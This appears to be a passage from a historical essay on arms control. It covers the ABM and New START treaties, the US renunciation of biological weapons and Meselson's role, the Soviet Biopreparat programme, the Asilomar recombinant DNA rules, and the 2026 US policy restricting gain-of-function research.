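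Von Hippel notes that the superpowers had developed such missiles in anticipation of missile defences. The treaty removed most of the reason for them, but both countries kept them, and each was on its way to 10,000 long-range warheads. Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" by counting weapons and ignoring the technology that made a first strike more tempting. But Cameron thinks the improvement in American weapons served a purpose, because it reassured allies who might otherwise have wanted their own.

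The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 under President George W. Bush. He used the withdrawal clause that Nixon's Pentagon had insisted on, and ordered new interceptor sites in Alaska and California. About a year after that order, Rathjens and Kaysen wrote that they saw no prospect of an effective defence of the population in the near future.

Limits on offensive weapons lasted until 5 February 2026, when New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian strategic forces, expired. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 delivery systems. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026) reported that Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for another year but said it got no reply. Two days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake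 deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026) described the two countries as having no arms control treaty, informal understanding or negotiations for the first time since the 1970s. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents and misunderstandings remained in force.

On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no deadline or format for it and did not commit to a new treaty, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* (2026). The United States wants China included in any new limits. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and China wants those two countries to make substantial cuts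 first.

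## Biological and chemical weapons in Washington and Moscow, 1963–1992

In the spring of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, shortly before they signed the missile defence treaty. The United States had already given up these weapons on its own, and the American biologist Matthew Meselson had campaigned against them for nine years. Meanwhile, Soviet biologists had helped persuade their government to begin the largest biological weapons programme any country has had.

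Scientists had promoted such weapons before. Early in the First World War the German chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders when the wind blew towards enemy trenches. He went to the front to supervise and recruited other scientists, including James Franck, who later led the Chicago report on the atomic bomb. German troops first used the gas on 22 April 1915 against French divisions at Ypres, as The Nation's *The Fight to Ban Chemical Warfare Helped Us Battle Covid-19* recounts. Haber hoped the gas would break the deadlock in the trenches, but by September the British were using chlorine too.

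The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their possession. The American Chemical Society lobbied against it alongside the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and veterans' groups, arguing that gas was more humane than explosives. The Senate shelved it without a vote in 1926. By 1931, every major power except the United States and Japan had ratified it, according to *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent*. In 1959 the Society was sponsoring speeches by generals who wanted more money for chemical and biological weapons.

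### Meselson's secret report

Meselson was a Harvard biochemist who had helped show how DNA copies itself. In the summer of 1963 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired him as a consultant and assigned him to study nuclear weapons in Europe, a subject he knew nothing about. He asked instead to study chemical and biological weapons, which no civilian agency had seriously reviewed.

American policy had become much more permissive by then. In 1943 President Roosevelt had promised that the United States would use such weapons only if an enemy used them first. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 435th NSC Meeting* dates the change to 1956, when the government decided to be ready to use them wherever they would make its forces more effective. Spending more than tripled under President Kennedy, reaching $300 million a year by 1964, and in 1961 he approved spraying herbicides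 on forests and crops in South Vietnam. Congressman Richard McCarthy later wrote that during the Cuban missile crisis the military had loaded aircraft with a virus meant to make people ill. By one estimate, it would have killed more than 1 per cent of those exposed.

At Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research centre in Maryland, a colonel showed Meselson a seven-storey building with false windows. In Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson recalled asking why the Army made anthrax spores there. The colonel replied that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason to stop, because few countries could afford nuclear weapons and the United States had nothing to gain from developing a cheap substitute that anybody could copy.

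Meselson also argued that germs take a day or more to make people ill, so they are little use in battle, and that America's existing weapons already gave an enemy good reason not to use germs. Some officials argued that the United States had to develop germ weapons to defend itself against them. Meselson replied that nobody could vaccinate an army against every possible germ, and that masks and filtered air, the best general protection, did not require weapons research.

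Meselson set out his criticisms in a secret report, which the agency filed away. He had hoped that secret information would give the report authority, but he came to think that it mainly limited how many people could read it. Soon afterwards, senior officials took an interest in chemical weapons because of a request from West Germany's defence minister, rather than the report. The minister wanted authority to use American chemical weapons stored in his country, and his request went straight to the secretaries of state and defence. More people read Meselson's papers as a result, but the weapons programmes continued.

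### The petition and the Army's accidents

For three years Meselson avoided publicity, partly because he feared it would interest other countries in the weapons. He changed his mind in 1966, when the United States was using herbicides and tear gas on a huge scale in Vietnam. He and his Harvard colleague John Edsall circulated a petition asking President Johnson to order a full review of policy, end chemical attacks on people and crops in Vietnam, and return to Roosevelt's rule.

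Meselson and a younger biochemist, Milton Leitenberg, approached prominent moderates first and expected liberals to follow. Twenty-two scientists, seven of them Nobel laureates, signed the version of the petition released in September 1966. About 5,000 had signed by February 1967, when the organisers delivered it to the White House. Johnson seems to have ignored the petition. The Pentagon started a review but abandoned it.

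Primack and von Hippel credit the petition with helping to make the weapons a public issue. Well-informed articles began to appear in about 1967, and the journalist Seymour Hersh published a forceful book the next year. But an Army accident drew far more attention. In March 1968 nerve gas drifted from a test at Dugway in Utah, and within three days more than 6,000 sheep were dead, some of them 45 miles away. The Army took fourteen months to admit that its gas had killed them.

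McCarthy had become interested in the subject after watching a television documentary. In April 1969 he learned that the Army planned to send 27,000 tons of chemical weapons across the country in about 800 railway wagons and sink them at sea. Many of the weapons came from the arsenal near Denver that had alarmed local scientists. After a public outcry, the National Academy of Sciences set up a panel under George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's former science adviser, who insisted on choosing the members himself and included Meselson.

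The panel found that American trains derailed about fifteen times a day. Its members also worried that loose equipment aboard the ships could fall on the bombs and set off an explosion. When an Army officer denied that anything was loose, Kistiakowsky produced a photograph he had taken a few days earlier. Technicians at the arsenal told Meselson that they could safely dismantle the bombs on site, as an Army advisory committee had already recommended. Two days after the panel reported in June, the Army agreed to do so. Four years later, it had not begun to destroy the nerve gas at the arsenal.

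### Laird and the 1969 review

President Nixon had no stake in the build-up, which had taken place under Kennedy and Johnson. But it was his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, who requested a review, according to the summaries of official papers in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Laird had just left Congress, where hostility to the weapons was growing. On 30 April Meselson explained the weapons to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a closed session. The White House ordered the review on 28 May, according to the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. Primack and von Hippel, writing before the official papers were public, attributed the order to growing interest in Congress, which may well have influenced Laird's request.

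Laird also changed how officials framed the question. That summer he told his staff to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped chemical warfare together with biological research. In October the National Security Council's review group asked officials to sort eleven issues under three headings: biological warfare, chemical warfare, and the Geneva Protocol's application to tear gas and herbicides (Nixon Library, 2019). The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which contains Nixon's decisions, begins by abolishing the joint term. Chemical weapons had many more supporters than biological ones, so as long as officials treated both as one subject, anyone who wanted to keep nerve gas had some reason to defend biological weapons as well.

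The Pentagon was divided and late with its contribution, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had to extend the deadline. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive biological programme, but Laird and many of his civilian officials saw little use for one. PSAC had also studied the question. According to Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009), it advised destroying the biological stocks and continuing only defensive research. The scientists considered the weapons slow and their effects hard to predict.

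Meselson had his own contact in the White House, Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard. Meselson recalled that they met by chance at Boston airport after Nixon's election. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

In July 1969 Meselson and Paul Doty, the Harvard chemist who had found him the job in 1963, led a one-day conference for 29 people, including Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff. Slater, the president of the Salk Institute, sent Kissinger a summary (Slater, 1969). The participants thought that biological weapons added nothing to nuclear deterrence, and they were very interested in a proposal that the United States renounce them without waiting for other countries. They also recognised that a limited stock of chemical weapons in Europe might be reasonable while the Soviet Union had one. Kissinger replied that the government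 would consider their suggestions.

The National Security Council spent most of its 18 November meeting on chemical weapons, tear gas and the Geneva Protocol. Kissinger and Laird had already discussed the issues by telephone, so they had probably largely settled the biological question. A week later, Nixon announced decisions close to what the July conference had favoured.

| | Biological weapons | Lethal and incapacitating chemicals | Tear gas and herbicides |
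|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Never | Only in retaliation | Allowed, and continuing in Vietnam |
| Stocks | To be destroyed | Kept | Kept |
| Research | Defensive only | Continued | Continued |

Nixon also promised to resubmit the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger committed the United States to supporting the aims of a British draft treaty against biological weapons.

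### The toxin decision

The announcement did not make clear what would happen to toxins, which are poisons produced by living things, such as the one that causes botulism. Chemists can also make some of them. If toxins counted as chemical weapons, the Army could keep them. Meselson says the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins, Laird wanted to keep those that chemists could synthesise, and the State Department wanted to give them all up. Kissinger's paper for the president recommended Laird's position.

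In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper called *What Policy for Toxins?* He usually presented himself as a technical adviser and avoided politics, but this time he included a section on the president's authority and credibility. He quoted a newspaper editorial writer who asked how a president could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. One evening in February, when Nixon was in Florida and about to decide on toxins, Kissinger telephoned Doty because he had mislaid the paper. He called back a few hours later to say that he had found it and that Nixon had renounced all toxins.

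Meselson says Kissinger later told him that the section on credibility was the only part of the paper that mattered to Nixon. This is second-hand, but other evidence supports it. Meselson's covering letter survives, an assistant marked up Kissinger's copy of the paper, and Nixon chose a stricter option than the one Kissinger had recommended. Primack and von Hippel go further and write that none of the president's government advisers had recommended a complete ban. This cannot be right if, as Meselson says, the State Department wanted one.

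### Did Meselson decide the matter?

Kissinger also gave Meselson some credit for the November decision. According to a record of their telephone call that evening, kept with Slater's letter, Meselson asked whether his paper had been useful. Kissinger said it had, because it showed people inside and outside the government working together. He added that the White House had acted quietly, which made it hard for opponents to organise. Kissinger's claim for the paper was fairly modest, and he had reason to be polite, since he wanted scientists to praise the decision. A few days later his staff drew up a list of eminent people who had praised it.

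Meselson's recollections suggest a warmer friendship with Kissinger than the letters do. In the interview, recorded when he was 94, he says that they were already good friends before 1969 and ate goulash at the same Harvard lunches. But on 26 November 1969 he wrote to Kissinger that he would be very glad if the New York Times were right to call him Kissinger's close friend and neighbour, but he did not even know where Kissinger had lived. He may only have been sparing Kissinger embarrassment, but the letter is a reason for caution about details recalled fifty years later.

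Tucker and Mahan explain the decision mainly by the weapons' low military value, the lack of a strong group in the armed forces to defend them, the accidents, and the prospect of good publicity. Their account fits most of the evidence. Laird started the review, PSAC recommended much the same policy as Meselson, and the Joint Chiefs had little support.

"Low military value" needs qualifying, however. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Nixon ended the programme just as it was succeeding, after 25 years of work. The weapons were of little use to the United States because it had nuclear ones, but they might be very useful to a poorer country, which was Meselson's argument for not developing them.

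Nerve gas killed the sheep at Dugway, and the leak that embarrassed the Army on Okinawa in July 1969 and the trains bound for the sea also involved chemical weapons. Yet the United States gave up its biological weapons, which had caused none of these scandals, and kept its nerve gas. The accidents probably created a demand for some dramatic gesture, and the biological programme was the easiest to give up. Laird made this possible by separating the two subjects.

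Without Meselson, Nixon would probably still have renounced biological weapons in 1969 or soon afterwards, though Congress and the press would have been less ready to welcome the decision. Meselson had more influence on the toxin decision. Nixon could easily have followed Kissinger's recommendation, and Meselson says the British also wanted to treat toxins as chemical weapons so that a biological treaty would not cover them. The 1972 convention bans toxins however they are made.

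### The herbicide survey

The zoologist E. W. Pfeiffer spent three and a half years trying to get the American Association for the Advancement of Science to investigate the spraying in Vietnam. He first proposed a study in June 1966. The association set up a committee, asked the Pentagon to arrange a study, and later suggested that the United Nations do one. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, replied that qualified scientists expected no seriously adverse consequences. When the association asked for his evidence, he cited a consensus of informed opinion and admitted there was little hard data. A contractor then reviewed 1,500 references, and an academy panel concluded that they contained little about the ecological effects of heavy spraying. Pfeiffer had asked for a study because this information was missing. American aircraft sprayed more than 3 million acres in the first two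 and a half years of this correspondence.

The association finally provided $50,000 in December 1969 and asked Meselson to organise a survey. He and three colleagues spent five weeks in South Vietnam in the summer of 1970. The Pentagon would not tell them where and when it had sprayed. Meselson got a letter of introduction from the South Vietnamese prime minister, and the South Vietnamese army then ordered helicopters for him from the US Army. The American commander also offered him a helicopter whose pilot had orders to fly wherever Meselson directed. The damage was easy to find from the air because the sprayed forests were full of dead trees.

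The team reported that aircraft had sprayed about half of the country's coastal mangrove forest, a fifth of its mature hardwood forest, and a considerable part of the farmland in the highlands, where about a million people grew barely enough to live on. Army officials had told the team that one heavily sprayed valley was uninhabited, but Meselson found houses there in aerial photographs, and according to the Army's own figures, 17,000 people lived there. The team found some evidence that spraying had increased stillbirths but called it inconclusive because the war had disrupted so much else.

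Meselson briefed the White House about two weeks before he presented the findings in public. In late December 1970, on the opening day of the association's meeting, the White House announced that it would phase out the spraying. The photographs of dead mangroves seem to have had the greatest effect on the public. But both the American commander, General Creighton Abrams, and the ambassador had asked Washington for permission to end the crop destruction, and officers who had seen the results of defoliation later judged it to be of little value. Nixon therefore had little to lose by stopping, and the survey gave him a good reason to stop quickly.

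The survey's most lasting scientific result was a better test for dioxin, a very poisonous contaminant in one of the herbicides. Laboratories could detect dioxin in food only above ten parts per billion, but a dose of less than one part per billion of body weight could kill a guinea pig. Meselson and his student Robert Baughman made the test about 10,000 times more sensitive and found dioxin in fish from Vietnam, which showed that it had entered the food supply.

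### Why chemical weapons lasted until 1993

Nerve gas works within minutes, so a commander can use it in battle, and the threat alone forces enemy troops to wear masks and heavy suits. Both superpowers had large stocks in or near Germany, and even the scientists at Meselson's conference thought that one side's stock might justify the other's. The Vietnam War was another obstacle. On the evening of Nixon's announcement, Kissinger told Meselson that the government could not make a major decision on tear gas until the war was over. The Senate did not approve the Geneva Protocol until the end of 1974, almost fifty years after the chemists' lobby had helped stop it.

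A treaty on chemical weapons also needed inspections, because neither side would give up weapons it valued without checking that the other had done the same. The biological treaty seemed to need them less. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) explains that the British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text. The United States had already renounced biological weapons and saw little use in them, so its officials had less reason to insist on inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, therefore banned a whole class of weapons but provided no way to check whether anyone still had them.

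Inspections for chemical weapons became possible in the late 1980s, after Mikhail Gorbachev accepted foreign inspectors and Iraq had used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population. By then American chemical companies had gone from opposing chemical arms control to supporting it. Meselson thinks they wanted to improve their reputation after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. Monsanto and DuPont each lent an employee to help work out what inspectors could see and sample in a factory without learning trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993, bans possession as well as use and has a detailed system of inspections.

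Governments later tried to add inspections to the biological treaty, but the United States withdrew from the talks in 2001. Meselson blames the American drug companies' trade association, which he says opposed factory visits without asking its members. After the talks had collapsed, Roy Vagelos, the former head of Merck, told him that he would have welcomed the visits, but other executives may have disagreed.

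### Yuri Ovchinnikov and the Soviet decision

Leitenberg, who had collected signatures for Meselson's petition, later spent years studying the Soviet programme and wrote the standard history of it with Zilinskas. He dates its massive expansion to the end of 1971, about four months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, puts the decision to expand between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet documents on the decision remain secret, so both men rely heavily on interviews.

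The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was making little progress. One of its scientists, Igor Domaradskij, recalled that the military considered closing it. Many generals thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also backward, because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and had the subject suppressed until 1964. In the early 1970s, when Western researchers were learning to move genes from one organism to another, most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology.

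Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist and an ambitious member of the Communist Party, wanted to catch up. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and was soon one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He reportedly told colleagues that the party leadership would give nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon.

According to Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who later defected, Ovchinnikov wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 urging it to use the new biology for weapons. He reportedly modelled his memorandum on a physicist's 1938 memorandum to Stalin about nuclear weapons. Ovchinnikov argued that the work was vital to national defence and would need large resources for many years. Pasechnik was sure that Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, must have supported Ovchinnikov.

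Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no particular interest in biological weapons and wanted influence and money to distribute. If so, he succeeded, as a secret decree in 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and another in 1974 promoted its use in medicine, farming and industry. American biologists had less reason to seek money through weapons work, because Congress was funding genetics. Aleksandr Baev, one of Ovchinnikov's colleagues, had noted with interest that its 1971 budget provided $10 million for the field.

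The Soviet generals had their own reasons to agree. They tended to copy any new American military technology, and they expected the United States to use genetic engineering for weapons. They also thought the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons, and it had recently fought China along their long border. Zilinskas suggests that the generals imagined using germs against the survivors of a nuclear war, or against China's much larger population. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the biological programme, was its strongest advocate in the military and had been looking for a way to save it.

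Ovchinnikov probably had more influence on Soviet policy than Meselson had on American policy. Without him and his colleagues, the old programme might have shrunk or closed, and no one else seems likely to have persuaded the leadership to pay for genetic engineering. But the case for this is weaker than it looks. Pasechnik never read the memorandum and only heard about it from friends. Most of the people interviewed were civilian scientists, who knew more about a famous biologist than about discussions among generals. The leadership had also ordered new chemical and biological preparations in 1967, in response to what it believed was a successful American programme. Without Ovchinnikov, a smaller and less advanced biological programme would probably have continued.

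### Biopreparat

The new programme had to be hidden because the convention would soon make it illegal. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that could pass for part of the pharmaceutical industry but reported to a secret directorate of the armed forces. Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes in *Biohazard* its network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health also had facilities. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole programme, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight were reserve factories, which together could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of receiving an order.

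Alibek writes that Biopreparat succeeded beyond the Kremlin's hopes, which is partly true of its research. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes attempts to combine genetic material from different organisms and to make germs harder for doctors to identify. After almost twenty years, genetic engineering had produced a good deal of science, but the stockpiles in 1990 still contained only traditional strains. Soviet delivery systems could not reach the United States apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports of germ warheads on intercontinental missiles.

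The Soviet programme also benefited from American openness. Theodor Rosebury, a leading scientist in the wartime American programme, had published two books that stressed the spread of germs through the air, and Soviet scientists used these books. One Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design.

Western governments knew very little about any of this. In 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials there blamed contaminated meat. During the 1980s Meselson, the leading campaigner for the treaty the Soviet Union was violating, called this explanation plausible. The Nation credits him with establishing in the early 1990s, after investigating in the city, that the anthrax had leaked from a weapons plant.

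### American disinformation

The United States may have encouraged the Soviet programme by lying about its own. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about American chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological work. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year.

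In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" and thought it might have reinforced Soviet suspicions. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision. He based this on interviews with officials and senior scientists, and on Central Committee documents that never mention the disinformation. The documents are weak evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992, starting fifteen years after the decision. Leitenberg also notes that Soviet intelligence never found a place where the supposed American programme could be operating.

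Soviet leaders had other reasons to doubt Nixon. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured the American laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so the buildings still looked much as the Army had left them. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons, though some of the scientists thought the briefings were crude propaganda. Zilinskas believes that senior intelligence officers knew the American programme had ended but had no incentive to say so.

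The disinformation may have helped Smirnov win an argument, but he and Ovchinnikov could have made their case without it by pointing to what genetic engineering might one day allow the Americans to do. The result was another mistaken arms race, this time against a rival that had publicly withdrawn. American scientists could not have corrected the mistake by opening a few laboratories to inspection, because a suspicious government could always suppose the work had moved elsewhere.

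### The 1989 defection and the failure to close the programme

Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, according to CISSM (2013), an arms control centre at the University of Maryland. In 1989 he defected to Britain and described the programme to British and American officials. Zilinskas dates the defection to March and Leitenberg to late October. The later date fits better with how quickly the two governments responded, since they demanded an end to the programme the next spring. Unlike Rotblat when he left the Manhattan Project, Pasechnik took what he knew to governments that could act on it.

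They got very little in return. Between May 1990 and July 1991, President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and their officials raised the programme with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. In 1986 the Politburo had discussed destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme, but destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. Leitenberg thinks the military regularly lied to Gorbachev, who was also losing control of eastern Europe, the Soviet republics and his own party. By then he depended on hardliners and was in a weak position to confront his generals.

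Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it. He seems to have thought a decree would be enough, but he left the officials who had run the programme in their posts. After more scientists defected, Russia agreed in September 1992 to let American and British experts visit its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then obstructed the arrangements until the talks ended in 1996.

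The civilian side went better. American and European funding helped convert Biopreparat's institutes to ordinary research and commercial work, and Western visitors could check their work. The funding also gave the weapons scientists another way to earn a living, and almost none of their materials or knowledge seems to have spread to other countries. But the three main military laboratories stayed closed to foreigners, and after Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials went back to denying that the Soviet Union had ever had an offensive programme.

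## Genetic engineering: the scientists' pause and the rules that followed, 1973–2026

In 1974, leading American researchers in genetic engineering asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments, while the Soviet Union was hiding a weapons programme built around the same technology. The US government had no rules on the subject yet, and within two years it had based its official policy on the researchers' proposals. Few technical experts have got what they asked for so quickly. Biologists have since tried to restrain two other kinds of research, with more mixed results.

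### The hazard feared in 1973

Certain enzymes cut DNA and leave short loose ends, which stick to the ends of other DNA cut in the same way. In the early 1970s biologists began using these enzymes to join DNA from unrelated species, and called the product recombinant DNA. They usually attached the piece that interested them to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmid into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The bacteria copied the attached DNA as they multiplied. By 1974 researchers had copied frog and fruit-fly DNA this way.

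Biologists had handled *E. coli* for decades without special precautions. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* suggests that it was the best-understood species, humans included. But some strains live in the human intestine and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a dangerous gene that escaped from a laboratory might spread widely. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risk, and the academy asked Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, to lead a committee.

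### The Berg letter and the pause

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a committee that included Paul Berg and David Baltimore asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would attach DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself independently, such as a plasmid. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. Its members admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

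Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal with the physicists' failed attempt in 1939 to keep fission research secret. Berg's committee was in a stronger position than Leo Szilard had been in 1939, because it had the academy's backing and its members included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had made some of the first recombinant plasmids. The pause was also temporary and applied to the members' own work, and as far as they knew, they were not racing an enemy.

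### How the Asilomar rules worked

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) sets out four levels of safeguards and the experiments to postpone.

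| Level | Example | Laboratory precautions | Bacteria and plasmids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Lab coats, no eating or smoking | Ordinary strains |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates sprays | Ordinary strains until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Putting mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Strains that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
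| High | Making a very dangerous germ resistant to antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste | Rigorously tested strains that can grow only in the laboratory |
| Postponed | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs | None considered adequate | None considered adequate |

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. A sealed room works only if people follow procedures, but a strain that cannot live outside the laboratory gives some protection even after a mistake. Using both barriers also multiplies the protection. If one bacterium in a thousand escapes and one in a million of those survives, only one in a billion does both, provided that the two failures are independent. The participants thought such strains could make the work safer by many orders of magnitude, but insisted that researchers test the strains before relying on them.

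They had little evidence for grading the experiments and expected their estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first". So they started with strict rules and planned to revise them as they learned more. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines based largely on their recommendations.

NIH could enforce these guidelines through its grants, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. A university laboratory that depended on NIH money had a strong reason to comply, but a company spending its own money did not. Military laboratories did not depend on NIH either. The Asilomar participants had noted that large-scale use in industry might cause serious problems later, but their statement does not mention weapons.

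### Cambridge and the critics

On the evening that NIH announced the guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA research in the city. He said that no person or group had "a monopoly on the interests at stake". The city set up a review board, which met in public twice a week that autumn and had Harvard and MIT scientists explain their plans to non-specialists. If the board could not agree on rules acceptable to the city council, the city might ban the research. In February 1977 the council allowed the research but required a local biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal rules.

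Citizens in six other places, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and San Diego, also worked out local rules. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* concludes from this that the biologists' self-policing was only a small part of how the country governed the research. Nearly everyone at Asilomar was a life scientist, and most had an interest in continuing the research. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes "an elite group" drawing up guidelines that the group hoped would let the science proceed. The participants asked how to do the experiments safely, which left little room for asking whether to do them, who would profit or how armies might use the results.

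These criticisms are fair, but Cambridge mostly added to the scientists' rules. A sceptical board that could have recommended much harsher restrictions spent months reviewing the research and still let it go ahead, which suggests that the basic scheme was sound. The biologists also gave the public something to debate by disclosing their worries. If they had kept quiet, Vellucci would probably have had no federal guidelines to improve on in 1976.

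The Asilomar approach also worked quickly, and its rules were easy to correct. NIH issued guidelines less than two years after the Berg letter and began to relax them in the late 1970s, as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safer than feared. Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so its strict local rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

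The biologists were very influential by most measures. The government heard them, took up the issue and adopted much of what they proposed. It is harder to say whether they reduced the danger, because there may not have been much of it. Their pause was reasonable given what they knew in 1974, but it is weak evidence that scientists can restrain themselves when the danger is large or the work is hard to give up.

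### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some researchers make a germ more harmful or more contagious to learn how it might evolve or to prepare vaccines. Critics call this dangerous gain-of-function research. In 2011 the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka reported altering bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2012 flu researchers paused such experiments for a year, and the US government stopped funding some of them from 2014 to 2017. Neither pause ended the dispute, because virologists disagreed about both how useful and how dangerous the work was.

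The government issued a series of oversight policies, the last of which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Gizmodo's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Limit Funding for Controversial Gain-of-Function Research* reports that officials at the signing suggested Covid-19 had leaked from a Chinese laboratory and falsely claimed that most scientists agreed. The office missed the deadline. In September 2025, Reason found signs that NIH was still funding risky research on viruses.

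The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* finally appeared in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making a germ more harmful, more contagious, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts. An independent review body must examine borderline proposals, normally within 90 days. Scientists who find that their work may have crossed the line must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules, and their institutions, can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

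Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such experiments, welcomes the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). He notes that most of the seven categories appeared in the Fink Report, an expert study that officials had neglected since 2004. Experts had therefore worked out much of the policy two decades before the government adopted it. Their ideas affected what the government banned, but anger about Covid-19 explains much better why it acted in 2025.

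Many microbiologists think the ban goes too far. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) warned that such broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, but research on how a virus evades vaccines could easily fall into one of the seven categories. Much will depend on how reviewers interpret serious harm to society, which the policy defines loosely. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. Meanwhile, an earlier suspension of borderline research continues.

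The government still relies mainly on conditions attached to federal funding, as NIH did in 1976. A university that receives federal money must report privately funded gain-of-function work, but the policy does not forbid that work. The policy only encourages companies that take no federal money to follow the rules. The government says it would need new legislation to stop such research everywhere.

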